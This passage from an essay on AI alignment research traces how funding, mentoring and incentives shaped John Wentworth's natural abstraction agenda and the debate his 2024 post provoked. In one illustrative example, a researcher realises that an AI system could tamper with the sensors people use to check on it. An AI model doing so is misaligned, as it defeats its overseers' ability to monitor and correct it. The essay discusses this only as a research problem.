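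Wentworth had a practical reason to insist on this. If MIRI had spent years on Wentworth's problem and got stuck, he should expect to get stuck too. Garrabrant proposed that Wentworth treat MIRI's record as at least as discouraging as if MIRI had worked on exactly his problem for half as long. He added that this was not very discouraging, because MIRI had averaged only about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade whose work was public enough to judge. That makes about 40 person-years, or 20 after halving. Wentworth replied "This all sounds right" to the message containing this estimate.

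Each endorsed the other's research programme, and by the end they disagreed mainly about where to start. Wentworth also expected reflection to matter a lot once AI systems improve themselves, but he thought it would be much easier to analyse after the simpler foundations had been worked out. He said that if he had expected reflection to be the main obstacle, his path would have looked a lot more like MIRI's.

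The best independent evidence for Garrabrant's explanation is that people at MIRI wanted something like a theory of abstraction before Wentworth was paid to produce one. Soares and Fallenstein listed ontology identification as an open problem in 2014, and Benson-Tilsen recommended Siegenfeld's work on multi-level models in August 2019.

But Garrabrant's inquirers were far from independent. His argument in effect applies the natural abstraction hypothesis to researchers, so it faces the same objection, that similar minds may reach the same concept because they are similar. MIRI selected the people in all three eras, and each group could read the previous group's work. By 2021, Garrabrant also had two years to read Wentworth. Even his closest colleagues did not fully converge, since Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with him, was teaching fellows about trust and self-trust in 2026.

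Small grants could also matter without any favouritism. If a field has about four visible researchers, the figure Garrabrant gave, paying one more person to work in public makes it about a quarter larger. The LTFF could have this effect without preferring abstraction itself, by keeping Wentworth, who did prefer it, from going back to data science.

### Writing, referees, short grants and mentors

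Public writing probably helped Wentworth more with readers than with funders. His forum posts were one of Habryka's main reasons for the first grant, but Kosoy had also written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments, and she got more money from a manager who had not fully understood her theory. A potential collaborator cannot rely on references as that manager did, and has to study a lot of learning theory before contributing to Kosoy's agenda. Wentworth's posts, by contrast, begin with examples about gases, pizza and bacteria.

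MIRI also left Wentworth an opening, because from 2017 to 2020 Soares and Yudkowsky spent their research time mainly on new directions that MIRI kept private. Garrabrant and a few others continued the public work. A newcomer in 2020 could read all of Wentworth's posts on abstraction, argue with him in the comments and try to extend his work, which nobody outside MIRI could do with its private research.

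MIRI's researchers had vouched for all five theorists, so their approval cannot explain why abstraction did better than the alternatives. It may, however, have limited the list to lines of theory that they could recognise as useful.

Short grants should have worked against research on abstraction, because theory is slow to produce results. In the comments on Wentworth's 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment*, one person said that junior researchers keep producing papers for longer than they should, and that without short-term grants that depended on visible progress, the commenter would have stopped sooner. Another pointed out that if good work can show no visible progress for years, funders will struggle to choose whom to support and to defend their choices.

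Wentworth escaped most of this. His six-month project in 2021 produced a theorem but not the promised test, yet his next grants were larger. Managers who had argued for giving proven researchers "a sort of tenure" were willing to wait. A beginner with the same result after six months might not have received a second grant, so short grants may help explain why Wentworth had few successors.

The shortage of mentors had the most direct effect on what people studied, at least for a few months. Wentworth was one of very few mentors offering theory in MATS's early programmes, though never the only one. MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists Kosoy as the mentor for a project on her learning-theoretic agenda. Mentoring alone does not seem to have made a subject central, since there is no sign that the agenda whose mentor stayed longer gained the most people.

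### Wentworth's complaint about easy problems

Wentworth believes that incentives shape research, but he thinks they have pushed the field away from work like his. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared most AI safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, though he lost them in the park. He took it as given that most researchers were doing this, linked to older arguments, and tried to explain how it had happened.

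His main explanation is a selection effect. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, each join a fellowship or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge find the truth. He produces some small results, which are easy to see even though their effect on humanity's safety is hard to measure, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

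A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 choose an easy one. Every six months, funders renew only those with visible results, who make up 10% of the people on the hard problem and 60% of those on the easy one. After one round, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one. After two rounds the expected numbers are 0.5 and 18, so the hard problem's share has fallen from half to about 3%, even though no funder in the example prefers easy problems. As Wentworth acknowledged, the model does not show whether the easy problems are the right ones to work on.

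He thought AI companies pick safety strategies in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI will tend to adopt the ideas of whichever safety thinker seems to allow racing.

He did not think selection explained everything, because newcomers also drift towards easy problems on their own. His example is Carol, who realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting any sensor, but sees no way to begin. She turns back to something easier and justifies it later, perhaps by saying that the simpler version is a useful step or that future AI systems will handle the rest. Often she needs no justification, because her friends treat her work as useful.

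Wentworth put most of the blame on recruitment. He believed that most newcomers came through effective altruism clubs at universities, and that ordinary science and engineering students did not know enough to see a way into the hard problems. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, whether or not they had a doctorate, and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He had tried training people instead and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. This fits what happened to his fellows, who mostly went elsewhere, but it is also a convenient explanation for him because it places less blame on his teaching.

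### The replies

His account of recruitment was partly wrong. According to a reply from MATS's perspective, only about 20% of its fellows in the previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. In its latest round, most applicants came through personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Student groups ranked below these sources.

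Leo Gao questioned Wentworth's standard. He argued that most work in any field is poor, and that progress can come from directions experts dismiss. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad. But he made a large exception to his claim about the whole field, conceding that interpretability was in decent shape and, with about ten times as much time left, might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems.

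Another critic argued that theorists don't agree on what the hard parts are, and that the lists Wentworth had linked to differ. Most researchers must therefore be wrong about at least some of the problem, and someone who refuses to be distracted by easier work may spend years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach. The critic thought this persistence had probably done as much damage as choosing problems because they are easier. The objection is strong because Wentworth's remedy only helps if people can recognise the hard problems in advance.

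One commenter called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and said the field's worst mistake was its delay in experimenting on real models. Someone supported this by quoting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had pointed out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before the theory of optics. A defender of theory replied that every technical subject, including machine learning, uses idealisations such as unlimited computing power.

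A researcher whom MIRI had once supported thought Wentworth had left out MIRI's influence. In this researcher's view, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling its research was hopeless. The researcher also thought MIRI's extreme pessimism sapped people's motivation, since there seemed little point in preparing for the case in which MIRI was right. If so, MIRI may have done more than any funder to keep people out of theory.

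Teaching may have pushed in the same direction. Another commenter complained that BlueDot, which runs widely recommended introductory courses on AI safety, had dropped its agent foundations module and was steering students towards experimental jobs at AI companies. A physics doctoral student then asked how to get started, and could think only of applying to MATS. Benson-Tilsen advised against it, arguing that the programme and its social circle would pull the student towards fashionable projects and that $30,000 a year to think independently would be better. Someone replying on MATS's behalf defended the mentoring and criticism it provides, but agreed that new researchers should not have to write competitive LTFF applications so early, and wanted some of them to get one or two years of unconditional funding.

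Gietelink Oldenziel, whose conference Wentworth had praised as a model, responded with a parody in which a physicist called John chooses "provocative dismissal" over learning what other researchers do. Opinions of Wentworth's post were still divided when LessWrong users reviewed the best posts of 2024. One reviewer gave it −4 and complained that Wentworth mainly disliked other people's taste. Another gave it +4 for its account of incentives and recruitment, but thought that researchers with good taste can also do great work by following their curiosity instead of aiming directly at the problem.

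### Whether abstraction is also under the streetlight

Wentworth aimed his model mainly at experimental research and did not apply it to his own agenda, but parts of it fit that agenda uncomfortably well. He had told Garrabrant that he expected fairly fast progress because he had seen "firsthand how tractable things are" when he worked directly towards a general theory. Bob could have said much the same about debate. Wentworth had also put off reflection in favour of questions he found easier, though he expected reflection to be central in the end. Carol does something similar when she says that a simpler version of the problem is a useful step.

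Wentworth had a better reason than Carol. He argued that one can understand a bacterium's agency without fully understanding a human's, but not the other way round, so the simpler case has to come first. Garrabrant agreed, although he had less reason than most to play down reflection.

The theory's development is also a mixed case. Carol would have stopped when finite distances turned out to be harder than infinite ones, but Wentworth and Lorell went back and dealt with the finite case. They have not yet dealt with the choice of variables.

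Visible output does not settle the matter, because in Wentworth's own model, researchers who produce it keep working whether or not their problem is important. A better test, which he suggested to Gao, is whether a piece of research will still be relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem. Natural latents might do well on this test because their definition does not mention any particular kind of AI system.

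One of his critics considered that generality a defect, and thought theories that ignore how companies actually build AI were almost certain to be useless in practice. On some days the critic was tempted to call all such theory streetlighting, because it offers the comfort of rigour without contact with evidence. Another reader replied that researchers can't find deception or goals inside a language model until they know what those things look like in general, and that natural abstractions might supply the building blocks.

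The critic also objected to the theory's usual examples, such as temperature, pressure and entropy. Nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of any of these, so if humans have existed for 200,000 years, they lacked these supposedly natural concepts for 99.8% of that time. People could tell hot from cold long before anyone could define temperature, which weakens the objection. But temperature is a convenient test case for a theory of concepts, because physicists have already worked out the right answer and anyone can check a new definition against it. Alignment needs concepts like what a person values, and nobody has an equation for that.
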